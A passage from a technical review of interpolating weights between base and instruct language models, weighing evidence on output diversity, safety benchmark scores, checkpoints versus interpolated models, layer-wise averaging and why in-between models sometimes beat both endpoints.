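Prompting doesn't seem to undo the narrowing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories from base models and their instruct versions under several prompting methods, including asking for many stories at once. The instruct versions' stories were substantially less varied under every method, and larger instruct models mostly produced less variety than smaller ones. Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, which left variety as low as before. They conclude that the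 cause is in the weights, which is some reason to think mixing the weights could help.

Hu and colleagues tested models along this line for Gemma 3 12B on NoveltyBench, which counts how many distinct answers a model gives to an open-ended prompt and also scores their usefulness. The average number of distinct answers ranged from about two to about nine. Some interpolated models scored high on usefulness and gave much more varied answers than the instruct model. But the usefulness score rewards novelty as well as quality, so a more varied model has an advantage on both measures.

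In a second test, *SimBench* (2025), models predict how groups divide between the possible answers to a question, using 20 social science datasets. After testing 45 models, *SimBench* reports a fundamental trade-off between standard alignment and simulating diverse human opinions. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the base model scored 7.7 on this test, the instruct model 18.2 and the best interpolated model 20.4.

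The base model has the most variety, so its low score is surprising if lost variety is the main obstacle. Predicting survey results must also depend on understanding the question and the group it describes, which instruction tuning appears to help with. The interpolated model may do well because it keeps most of that understanding while putting less probability on any single answer. However, it beats the instruct model by only 2.2 points, and Hu and colleagues picked the best λ after seeing the scores.

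### Safety scores

Interpolating towards the base model weakens the instruct model's safety training, so Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests on models along the line. They report that toxicity gets worse towards the base model, while hazardous knowledge stays about the same. They also report that no interpolated model was less safe than the base model, which is already public.

The toxicity test was ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. In the testing software used, the model has to say whether each statement is hateful, so a high score means it recognises hate speech, not that it avoids producing it. The Gemma 3 score stayed between 43.2% and 43.3% from the base model to λ = 0.5, reached 58.2% at λ = 0.9 and then jumped to 86.4% at λ = 1. A straight line between the scores at the two ends would give about 82% at λ = 0.9.

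The yes-or-no score stays flat below 50% across half the line, which suggests that those models gave nearly the same answer to every statement. If so, the score doesn't measure their attitude to hate speech or even their ability to recognise it. About two-thirds of the total improvement comes in the last tenth of the line, where the other scores also have unexplained jumps. This could mean that the ability needs nearly the full weight difference, or that the instruct model received a prompt that made the task clearer.

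The other test, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a lower score is safer. The scores hardly changed, which is unsurprising because instruct models generally keep such knowledge but learn to refuse requests for it, and a multiple-choice question gives them little reason to refuse.

Neither test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which is the behaviour that weakening post-training seems most likely to damage. The comparison with the base model isn't very reassuring either, because base models have had little or no safety training. Someone who replaces an instruct model with the λ = 0.5 version needs to compare refusals between those two models. Hu and colleagues warn that any interpolated model needs rigorous safety testing before use.

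## Saved checkpoints compared with interpolated models

İrsoy and colleagues use interpolated models as a stand-in for unreleased checkpoints. They mention a suggestion from earlier work that the line between the base and instruct models may reproduce the whole course of training, but leave a proper comparison to future work. If the suggestion is right, a curve of scores against λ could be read as a record of instruction tuning, and the model at λ = 0.5 would show roughly what the instruct model was like halfway through its training.

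### Why the two could differ

Suppose post-training has to move two weights by one unit each, and the loss is much more sensitive to weight A than to weight B. Each training step closes half of the remaining gap for A and 5% of it for B:

| Model | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint after 2 steps | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Checkpoint after 10 steps | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Checkpoint after 50 steps | 1.00 | 0.92 |
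| Interpolated, λ = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Interpolated, λ = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An interpolated model always has the same fraction of the fast change as of the slow change. A checkpoint has nearly all of the fast change and little of the slow one, so no value of λ reproduces it. In a real model, the mismatch might be larger than this, or it might hardly affect behaviour.

When training starts from random weights, interpolated models differ greatly from saved checkpoints. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) studied the line from an image classifier's initial weights to its final ones. For ResNet-18, a standard network, the loss stayed flat along most of the line and fell only near the trained end. In actual training, a network learns to classify many images long before training finishes. When they started from a network pretrained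 on a larger image collection, the loss instead fell steadily along the line.

Instruction tuning also starts from a pretrained network, so loss should change more smoothly along the straight line between the base and tuned weights. But a smooth loss curve doesn't show that training followed that line. Vlaar and Frankle found that the curve's shape didn't even reliably indicate how well training had gone. For instance, using less training data lowered or removed the barriers in the curve but made the final network less accurate.

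### The evidence for using one in place of the other

İrsoy and colleagues cite *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, in which Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to choose pretraining data using little compute. They trained a model with 130 million parameters on Wikipedia and books, then trained many copies of it, each on a different slice of text, such as the papers from one academic field in certain years. To predict how a model trained on two slices would perform, they averaged the weights of the two copies. They then trained a model on both slices to check the prediction.

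The averaged model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was a good predictor of the perplexity of the model trained on both sets of data. Across 50 pairs of slices from academic papers, the correlation between the two was 0.96 on text from other sources. For 20 pairs of Wikipedia topics, it was 0.99. On held-out text from the academic slices themselves, it was 0.85.

A high correlation means that the averaged models rank the data mixtures in nearly the right order, but they could all still be worse than the real models by a similar amount.

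The averaged models are also the wrong kind for this purpose. If training changes the two copies by Δ₁ and Δ₂, their average is

θ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂,

which combines two finished training runs. The main experiments never compare a point between the start and end of one run with a checkpoint from that run, and they involve no instruction tuning. Na and colleagues also leave open how much separate training the copies can have before their average stops being informative. Their results are some evidence that small weight changes roughly add up, but say little about whether λ can stand in for time.

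Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, come closer to testing the substitution. They try to work out what mixture of data someone used to fine-tune a model, given only the weights before and after. For this they create 15 evenly spaced models on the line, which they call pseudo-checkpoints. At each one, they take sample texts from every category that might have been in the training data and compute

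score = −g · v / ‖v‖,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the sample and v is the vector from the pseudo-checkpoint to the fine-tuned weights. The score is high if training on the sample would push the model towards the fine-tuned weights. Categories that made up more of the real training data should score higher, and a small neural network converts the scores into estimated shares.

To test the method, they fine-tuned BERT and the smallest GPT-2 on 40 known mixtures from each of four text-classification datasets. They also ran it with real checkpoints in place of the pseudo-checkpoints. These are the average errors in the estimated shares, where 0.10 means that an estimate was off by ten percentage points:

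| Models used | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| Linear interpolation | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| Spherical interpolation | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| None (guessing equal shares) | 0.154 | 0.154 |

Linear interpolation worked better than the real checkpoints. This helps anyone trying to recover training data, but it is also evidence that the two are not equivalent, because equivalent models would have given about the same errors. Huang, Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in real training, such as the random choice of examples at each step. Geometry may also contribute, because the direction to the fine-tuned model is the same from every point on the straight line but keeps changing between real checkpoints.

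The poor result for spherical interpolation is odd because it normally produces almost the same weights as linear interpolation when the endpoints are this closely related. Either the method is very sensitive to tiny differences or the two versions differed in some other way. The comparison covers only errors in the estimated shares, not the weights or test scores of the two kinds of model. BERT and GPT-2 each went through a single short stage of fine-tuning, whereas nearly every current instruct model goes through several stages with different objectives. Huang, Goyal and colleagues say it is an open question whether interpolation is a useful proxy for that kind of training.

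### What real checkpoints show

A few researchers have measured scores during post-training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) did so in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, using OpenLLaMA 3B, an open copy of Meta's first Llama design. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that produced InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned the model on chatbot conversations, then gave it ten rounds of a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained the model on the selected answers.

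The reward rose over the rounds, while translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. A checkpoint from the middle of this run could therefore beat both the first and last models on common sense, as some interpolated models do on knowledge tests, but translate worse than the first model.

OpenLLaMA is old and small by current standards. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, provide a more recent example, though their models are even smaller, at 720 million parameters. Their paper is about choosing pretraining data. To find out whether the benefits would survive instruction tuning, they tuned their models for five epochs (complete passes through the data) on Tulu 3, a public collection of requests and answers.

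Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, towards the end of a run so that the weights settle. Most saved checkpoints come from before this point, so they may look worse than models whose training was meant to end when the checkpoint was saved. Fan and Jaggi therefore split off a copy before the end of each epoch and lowered its learning rate to zero over the last fifth of the epoch. The main run then resumed from the point of the split. This gave them five finished models.

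Three measures of these models moved differently:

- The score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, improved smoothly with longer tuning.
- The loss on educational web pages got worse in every epoch.
- The loss on instruction data kept out of training was lowest after two or three epochs, at about 0.75 to 0.76, and rose to about 0.80 after five.

The models kept getting better at following instructions after they began to overfit the instruction data. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on that data came two or three epochs before the one with the best IFEval score. The untuned models predicted web text best.

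When post-training has several stages, the endpoint scores can be an even worse guide to the checkpoints between them. Olmo 3 Think 32B had the same chat score after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of reinforcement learning, so a straight line between the two scores is flat. But the checkpoint saved between those stages, after preference tuning, scored 9.5 points higher.

Interpolating between the fine-tuned and final models is unlikely to reproduce that checkpoint. If reinforcement learning undid the change that had raised the chat score, the final weights may contain little of it, and then no mixture of the two models can restore it.

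### Early stopping and averaging

If a model forgets more the longer it trains, stopping sooner should reduce the forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing checkpoints saved after two, four, six and eight of their ten rounds with models made by averaging the weights from before and after RLHF in various proportions. They also tried several ways of limiting how much the model changed during training, including penalties on changes to its weights or outputs, and LoRA.

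Every method reduced forgetting but gave up some reward. Lin and colleagues report that averaging offered better combinations of reward and retained ability than nearly all the alternatives. They don't name the exceptions, so their text leaves some doubt about whether averaging clearly beat early stopping.

Their line also starts from the fine-tuned model, not the base model. Averaging their two endpoints keeps everything the model learned in supervised fine-tuning and weakens only the effects of RLHF. The averaged model therefore has no single position on the base-to-instruct line, and the result concerns only the losses caused by RLHF.

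Averaging also compared well with replaying pretraining data, the remedy OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Averaging still did better than replay on common sense and translation, though worse on reading comprehension. The researchers suspect that even this much text was too small a sample of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens to protect every ability. Averaging is also much more convenient, because it needs no pretraining data and researchers can choose the proportion of each model after training.

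Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a more explicit comparison with early stopping in *PEFT-Arena*. They asked whether fine-tuning changes a model more than its gains require. They trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 50,000 mathematics examples and, separately, on 23,000 medical ones. They then measured its skill in the new subject and its general ability, defined as the average score on IFEval, Natural Questions and BBH. Training all the weights on mathematics raised the mathematics score from 35.3 to 50.6 but lowered general ability from 47.0 to 34.2.

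Next they tested models interpolated between the trained model and the base model. Moving partway back to the base model often recovered general ability while keeping much of the mathematics gain. They call this overshoot, a sign that training had gone too far. There would be no such sign if the mathematics gain had shrunk in step with the recovery in general ability.

Huang, Peng and colleagues tested whether overshoot comes only from training for too long, in which case an earlier checkpoint would be as good as an interpolated model. They plotted both kinds of model on one graph, with the new skill on one axis and general ability on the other. The two curves bent in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that early stopping can't reach the best trade-off available through interpolation, and that overshoot is more than overfitting late in training.

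The example with two weights suggests one possible reason. If the fast change causes most of the loss of general ability, an early checkpoint already contains all of that change, while an interpolated model contains only part of it. Palit and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model on new biographies. Recall of some old facts collapsed almost at once and partly recovered later, so a checkpoint saved during the collapse would have forgotten more than the final model. But nobody has shown that this explains the results for mathematics and medicine.

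Neither paper compares saved checkpoints with interpolated models on the full path from a base model to a general-purpose instruct model. Lin and colleagues studied only the RLHF part, and *PEFT-Arena* trained on narrow subjects. Still, the best available evidence is against using interpolated models as substitutes for saved checkpoints. İrsoy and colleagues' curves describe models that anyone can make by mixing weights, but they shouldn't be read as a record of how a model changes during instruction tuning.

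### Paths that are not straight

*PEFT-Arena* takes its name from parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a group of methods that train only a small number of parameters. LoRA is the best known. Another, orthogonal fine-tuning, rotates the existing weight matrices instead of adding something to them. Halfway between a matrix and its rotated version, the straight-line average is generally not a rotation of the original. Huang, Peng and colleagues therefore returned to the base model by shrinking the rotation, with a setting of 0 for the base model and 1 for the fully tuned one. Here are the scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

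| Model | Mathematics | General ability after mathematics training | Medicine | General ability after medical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| Rotation setting 0.4 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 48.8 | 48.2 |
| Rotation setting 0.8 | 46.9 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| Fully tuned | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 42.4 |

At a setting of 0.4, the model scored higher than both endpoints on every measure. It beat the fully tuned model by only about a point or less in mathematics and medicine, which could easily be noise. Its lead in general ability is more convincing, at about 3 points after mathematics training and nearly 6 after medical training.

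Linear interpolation did worse than reducing the rotation. At λ = 0.3, the linear mix of the base and mathematics models scored 43.9 in both mathematics and general ability, and its general ability was below that of either endpoint. At the same setting, the model with the smaller rotation scored 45.8 in mathematics and 48.6 in general ability. The comparison isn't quite even, because the rotation formula uses the square root of λ, so a setting of 0.3 keeps about 55% of the parameters that control the rotation rather than 30%. Having moved further from the base model could explain the higher mathematics score, but it is a poor explanation for the better general ability, which usually falls as a model moves away.

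### Averaging different layers by different amounts

Interpolation normally uses one proportion for the whole network. To test whether that is best, Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups (layers 1–8, 9–17 and 18–26). They averaged one group at a time with the pre-RLHF model and left the other two unchanged.

The trade-off differed between groups of layers. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on language tests, so there was no trade-off over part of the range. The same happened with two other training methods, DPO and PPO. Lin and colleagues think the early layers represent basic features of language that both kinds of task need.

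They then developed a way to choose a separate proportion for each group. If α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of the RLHF model in the three groups, the method keeps their average fixed and looks for the values that maximise

Σ log p(answer | prompt),

summed over about 2,000 high-reward answers that the RLHF model wrote itself. Here p is the probability that the averaged model gives to the answer. Fixing the average keeps the model from simply returning to the RLHF weights, which would make those answers more likely but also bring back the forgetting. The search needs no examples of the abilities it is meant to protect.

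Three groups worked better than six or nine. With more groups, the reward rose but reading comprehension fell, probably because the extra freedom let the method fit the high-reward answers too closely.

Lin and colleagues also applied the method to two 7B chat models that other developers had trained with DPO:

| Model | Chat win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
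| Zephyr 7B β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| Averaged by layer group | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Averaged by layer group | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

In both cases the averaged model Pareto-dominates the original on these four measures. The differences are small, and those in common sense and chat are too small to rely on. Still, weakening DPO did not visibly lower the chat scores, even though the training was meant to improve chat.

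*PEFT-Arena* offers another reason to treat layers differently. Orthogonal fine-tuning often rotated the later layers of Qwen2.5 7B much more than the early ones. Huang, Peng and colleagues tried shrinking the other layers' rotations towards the average of the first five layers or towards the rotation of the least-rotated layer. Both versions recovered most or all of the general ability lost in fine-tuning and scored slightly higher in the new subject than the fully tuned model.

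However, the two layer-by-layer versions were not clearly better than shrinking every layer by the same amount. After mathematics training, the uniform setting of 0.4 beat both versions on both scores. After medical training, the layer-by-layer versions scored about a point higher in medicine and about half a point lower in general ability. Their main advantage is that the training run determines how far to shrink each layer, so nobody has to test a range of settings.

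## Why an in-between model can beat both endpoints

Suppose the base model is as good as possible at task A and the instruct model is as good as possible at task B. Along the line between them, let the losses on the two tasks be

L_A = ½λ² and L_B = ½(1 − λ)².

Let a third task, C, have the loss ½(λ − ½)².

| λ | Loss on A | Loss on B | A and B together | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
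| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.313 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.031 | 0.313 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.410 | 0.080 |
| 1 (instruct) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

There is a trade-off between A and B everywhere on the line, but it isn't zero-sum. Moving from λ = 1 to 0.9 lowers the loss on A by 0.095 and raises the loss on B by only 0.005, a ratio of 19 to 1. Around λ = 0.5 the ratio is 1 to 1. A smooth curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, so a small step away from that point barely raises the loss. This may be why İrsoy and colleagues could recover most of Llama 2 70B's few-shot accuracy with hardly any decline in chat performance.

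On A or B alone, one endpoint still beats the midpoint. The midpoint beats both endpoints only on C, where the best model lies partway between them. Tasks like C may not be rare, because many tests draw on more than one ability. An exam question might need both recall of a fact, which favours the base model, and an understanding of the question, which favours the instruct model. The sum of the losses on A and B is (λ − ½)² + ¼, which is lowest at the midpoint. If a share w of a test's loss comes from A and the rest from B, the best model is at λ = 1 − w. The peak would therefore vary with the mixture, and for Gemma 3 12B it is at λ = 0.4 on MMLU-Pro but at λ = 1 on IFEval.

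### When the curves have other shapes

The example assumes that the losses are smooth and convex, meaning that their curves have no kinks and, between any two points, never rise above the straight line joining them. One reason to expect convexity is that the usual loss is a convex function of the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. If the weight difference is small enough for the logits to change linearly with λ, the loss is also convex in λ.

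Without smoothness, even a small step away from an endpoint can raise the loss on that endpoint's task noticeably. If the losses on A and B were λ and 1 − λ, for example, they would add up to 1 everywhere, and the trade would be zero-sum. The first step can also raise the loss noticeably if the endpoint isn't at the optimum for its task, for instance because training stopped early. Without convexity, the midpoint can be worse than both ends, as it was for the small network whose hidden units were in a different order.

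Test scores add a further complication because a single mistake can make a written answer fail. If a model gets each of 200 tokens acceptably right with probability 0.999, independently, it completes the whole answer 82% of the time. If the probability is 0.995, that falls to 37%. A small rise in loss can therefore cause a large drop in the score, which could be why interpolated models did worse against the chord on written answers than on multiple choice.

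There is evidence from images and text that some abilities peak partway through fine-tuning. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned six models that match pictures with text. At each checkpoint, they tested whether the model could match a photograph to a description that left out the subject's name, such as "a bird with" followed by a list of features. They also noted which checkpoint was best at naming the classes in the training domain, since a developer would normally keep that one.

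On collections with other classes, the description score peaked before that checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases, then typically fell by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Noise in the scores will produce some early peaks, but it should do so in the training domain too, where only 11 of 24 cases peaked early. In one model, mixing the weights back towards the pretrained ones recovered part of the drop and kept strong scores in the training domain, but this was a single training run, so it is weaker evidence than the count of peaks.

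### Gains that chance could produce

Some of the reported gains from models between base and instruct may not be real. An experimenter who tests nine values of λ and reports the best one will usually find a gain, even if λ makes no difference.

Kiss and colleagues measured this effect with small image classifiers and 10,000 test images. They moved one trained network towards a second, independently trained one, with or without first aligning the two by reordering hidden units. They also moved it in random directions. Each time they recorded the gain at a λ they had fixed using only the training images, and then the gain at whichever λ did best on the test images. These are the average gains in accuracy for networks 16 times the standard width, in percentage points:

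| Direction of movement | λ fixed beforehand | Best λ on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Towards an aligned network | +0.181 | +0.227 |
| Towards an unaligned network | −0.073 | +0.056 |
| Random | −0.002 | +0.031 |

With λ fixed, only moving towards the aligned networks gave a gain. Moving towards the unaligned networks gave a small loss, and moving in random directions gave no gain. When λ was picked on the test, the unaligned networks gave a small gain and the random directions gave a gain too.

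A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For accuracy a on N questions, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a)/N).

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error is about 0.45 points at an accuracy of 42%. The GPQA scores that Hu and colleagues report are consistent with a total of 1,192 questions, which would give a standard error of about 1.4 points. But 1,192 is the sum of GPQA's three nested sets, which have 546, 448 and 198 questions. If the researchers pooled these sets, they had only 546 different questions, many of them counted two or three times, and the standard error is about 2.1 points.

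Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this noise, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. If these make up one in five questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro and between 1.3 and 2 points on GPQA.

The effect of choosing λ can be removed from the results of Hu and colleagues by looking only at the midpoint, which anyone might have chosen beforehand. The table gives the lead over the better of the two endpoints, in points:

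| Model | MMLU-Pro, λ = 0.5 | GPQA, λ = 0.5 | GPQA, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.8 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.7 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.5 | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +3.6 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.9 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.2 | −0.3 | +1.5 |

On MMLU-Pro, the gains for Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 7B are at least four standard errors, so sampling error can't plausibly explain them. Qwen2.5 3B has the largest gain, but that gain depends on an instruct score that may be an artefact of prompting. The gains for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 1.5B are within two standard errors of zero, and Llama's midpoint scores lower than its instruct model.

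The GPQA gains average only 0.1 points at the midpoint. Choosing the best λ for each model raises the average to 1.2 points and makes all seven gains positive, but this probably isn't evidence of a consistent effect. Hu and colleagues cite Llama's GPQA score of 33.0% at λ = 0.7, against 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the instruct model, as evidence that their results extend to another family. The 1.5-point lead over the base model is about one standard error, even before allowing for the choice among nine models.

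There are about three solid cases of an in-between model beating both endpoints on MMLU-Pro, plus the few-shot averages from İrsoy and colleagues. These results need an explanation, though perhaps not a very elaborate one.

### A move to flatter ground

Hu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the shape of the loss. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, and flat if they raise it slowly. They suggest that instruction tuning moves a model into a sharp minimum, where its predictions are very confident, while the base model lies in a broad, flat basin. Interpolation would then move the weights out of the sharp minimum towards a flatter region, which earlier work has linked to better calibration and better performance on new data.

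They didn't measure curvature at any λ, so this remains a hypothesis. They support the claim that the two models lie in a connected region by citing Frankle and colleagues, who compared two copies trained from a shared starting point, not a trained model with its starting point. Later measurements between base and instruct models support a smooth connection but don't establish which end is flatter. Measuring confidence can't replace measuring curvature, because confidence depends on how a model divides its probability between answers, while sharpness depends on how fast the loss changes with the weights.

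The hypothesis also doesn't predict a peak, which is a bigger problem. If the base model is on the flattest ground and flatness improves accuracy, then accuracy should keep rising all the way to the base model. For accuracy to peak in between, something else must make the instruct model better in some respect. But two opposing effects can produce a peak without any difference in flatness. In the example that opened this section, every loss has the same curvature at every λ, and task C is still best in the middle.

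Researchers could easily test this hypothesis by adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights at each λ and measuring how much the loss rises. If the loss rises just as much at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 1, flatness is not the explanation.

Experiments by Kiss and colleagues count against the cruder explanation that any small disturbance helps an overtrained model. Moving the weights in random directions at a fixed λ gave no gain. When the researchers moved every weight by the same amount as before but reversed about half of the changes at random, accuracy fell by about 0.08 points. The gain therefore depends on moving towards another trained network.

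### Less confidence

Instruct models are badly overconfident, and interpolation makes them less so. Lower confidence alone can't change which answer a model ranks highest, so it doesn't explain why interpolation also makes them more accurate.

Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for overconfidence, divides all the logits by the same number. Dividing them by two changes the probabilities to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The model is less confident, and its calibration may be much better, but the first option is still first. Hu and colleagues make the same point when they explain why temperature scaling can't replace interpolation. (Lower confidence does change results when a model samples its answers at random, but that isn't how multiple-choice tests work.)

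Accuracy can improve only if the model ranks the options differently. Kiss and colleagues counted how often this happened in their image classifiers. The interpolated network's logits were very nearly a constant multiple of the original network's, and on average the two networks gave the same answer for 9,880 of the 10,000 images. For 111 of the others, the interpolated network gave the original network's second choice. About 60 of the changes corrected a mistake and about 40 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which left a small net gain in accuracy.

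The language models' scores don't fit the confidence explanation either. In Gemma 3 12B, calibration error keeps falling as λ decreases to 0, the base model, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro starts to fall again below λ = 0.4. In Qwen2.5 3B, calibration error rises from 0.04 to 0.27 between λ = 0 and 0.9, while accuracy also rises, from 32.1% to 37.8%. Overconfidence and lower accuracy may both result from post-training, but one doesn't appear to cause the other.

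### Averaging as a cheap ensemble

Long before anyone interpolated language models, researchers improved predictions by running several models and averaging their outputs. Such a group is called an ensemble. It works when the models make different mistakes, as in this question, to which A is the right answer:

| Option | Base logit | Instruct logit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
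| C | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The base model answers B and the instruct model answers C, both of which are wrong, but their average gives the right answer. This can't happen with only two options, because if both models score the wrong option higher, so does any average of them.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues found in 2021 that mixing the weights of a pretrained image classifier and its fine-tuned version, a method called WiSE-FT, made the fine-tuned model more robust to unfamiliar kinds of image. Model soups, introduced a year later, average the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different training settings. Both methods produce a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original, while running two models takes twice as much.

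If the logits change linearly with λ, mixing the two models' weights is the same as mixing their logits, so the interpolated model is an ensemble of its endpoints. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that interpolation approximates Bayesian model averaging, which averages predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. They acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why the mixed model should beat both endpoints.

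This explanation makes a prediction that is easy to check. An interpolated model should give nearly the same answers as an ensemble that mixes the outputs of the base and instruct models in the same proportions. Hu and colleagues didn't run that comparison. Kiss and colleagues did for their image classifiers, choosing the proportions on one part of the test images and measuring accuracy on the rest:

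| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One network | 95.0 |
| Mixed weights | 95.2 |
| Mixed logits | 95.8 |
| Both methods combined | 95.8 |

Mixing weights gained only about a quarter as much as mixing logits, and near the original network the two methods changed the logits in substantially different directions. If the interpolated network's corrections came from the second network, they should have matched that network's top predictions unusually often. They matched in about 41 of 60 cases, but they also matched the top predictions of an unrelated network trained on the same images in 39.

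So mixed weights aren't simply an ensemble in these networks. But base and instruct models are much closer together than independently trained networks, so mixing their weights should approximate an ensemble better. The ensemble explanation therefore remains plausible for them.

### Different features

An ensemble gains from combining models only if they make different mistakes. Lin and colleagues use a very simple classifier to give a theoretical reason why averaged models might gain in the same way.

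Suppose an input contains many features that a model could use, such as the shape and texture of a dog in a photo. Each feature is weak and fails with probability p. Two models each rely on n features, of which they share n_o. Averaging the two models produces one that uses the features of both, and a more varied set is less likely to fail all at once.

The benefit depends on how similar the models' tasks are. If both models sort images into the same categories, each one's features are useful to the other. If the categories have nothing in common, the borrowed features carry no information about the right answer. Lin and colleagues prove that the average gain in accuracy is larger for similar tasks than for unrelated ones by

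F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1 − p)√n),

where F is an increasing function that converts the strength of the evidence into accuracy. With 16 features per model and p = 0.5, the second term in the formula is F(2). The first is F(2.83) if the models share no features, F(2.31) if they share half, and F(2) if they share them all, in which case the difference is zero. Going from 2 to 2.83 is an improvement by a factor of √2, the same as from averaging two independent measurements.

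Lin and colleagues then extend the argument to transformers by analogy. If ordinary language tasks and the reward depend on the same features in the early layers, averaging those layers should improve both, as it did in their experiments.

The prediction was correct, but other explanations also fit the result. RLHF may have changed the early layers more than necessary, so partly restoring them didn't reduce the reward. The researchers didn't measure which features either model used. Their proof covers a one-layer classifier and assumes two models that learned partly different features, whereas an instruct model inherits nearly all of its features from the base model. If the two models in the example share 15 of their 16 features, the first term is F(2.03), hardly different from F(2). Feature diversity may well matter when averaging separately trained models, but the theory implies a small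 effect between a base model and its own instruct version.

### Endpoints that solve different problems

Researchers can test whether two endpoints solve different problems, and whether the model between them can solve both sets, without knowing what the internal features are. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, did this for diffusion language models, which start with blanked-out text and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

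One experiment used Dream 7B, a diffusion model converted from Qwen2.5 7B. One endpoint was Dream fine-tuned on 100,000 mathematics examples. The other was the original Dream plus the weight change from fine-tuning Qwen on the same examples. The two weight changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.009, but some mixtures of the two models did better at mathematics than either endpoint.

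Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues looked for the reason by taking the problems that Dream had failed before fine-tuning and sorting them by which endpoint could now solve them. Each endpoint solved some that the other didn't. The best mixture solved nearly all of the problems that both endpoints had solved and a large share of those that only one had solved. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, though it comes from the first 200 questions of each of two tests, and the researchers analysed the mixture that scored best.

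Their larger experiments used a better selection method. For each family of released models, they chose the proportions on one test and kept them for all the others. On those others, the mixtures beat the post-trained diffusion models by an average of 2.6 points for general instruction tuning and coding, and 3.7 points for more specialised training.

Both endpoints in this study had been through post-training, so each had learned something the other lacked. A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, but it answers some questions that its instruct version gets wrong. Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused Qwen2.5 7B to lose the right answer on 8.2% of questions and gain it on 11.0%. A model that kept every right answer from both versions would therefore beat the instruct model by 8.2 points and the base model by 11.0. The solid gains on MMLU-Pro are about two points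 over the better endpoint. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it suggests that an interpolated model could gain this much without keeping every right answer from both endpoints. Hu and colleagues report total scores and not which questions each model got right, so their results can't confirm this.

The diffusion study also includes a control that is closer to ordinary interpolation. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues weakened each model's own post-training without adding anything from another model, which moves it back along the line towards its base. Across seven pairs of models and tests, the best weakened versions averaged 74.2%, compared with 72.3% for the fully post-trained models and 76.8% for the mixtures. The 1.9-point gain from weakening is inflated because they used the same tests to choose how much to weaken the post-training.

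The results for one model are still interesting. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 3B, from Nvidia, scored as follows on IFEval:

| λ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (%) | 28.4 | 60.9 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 |

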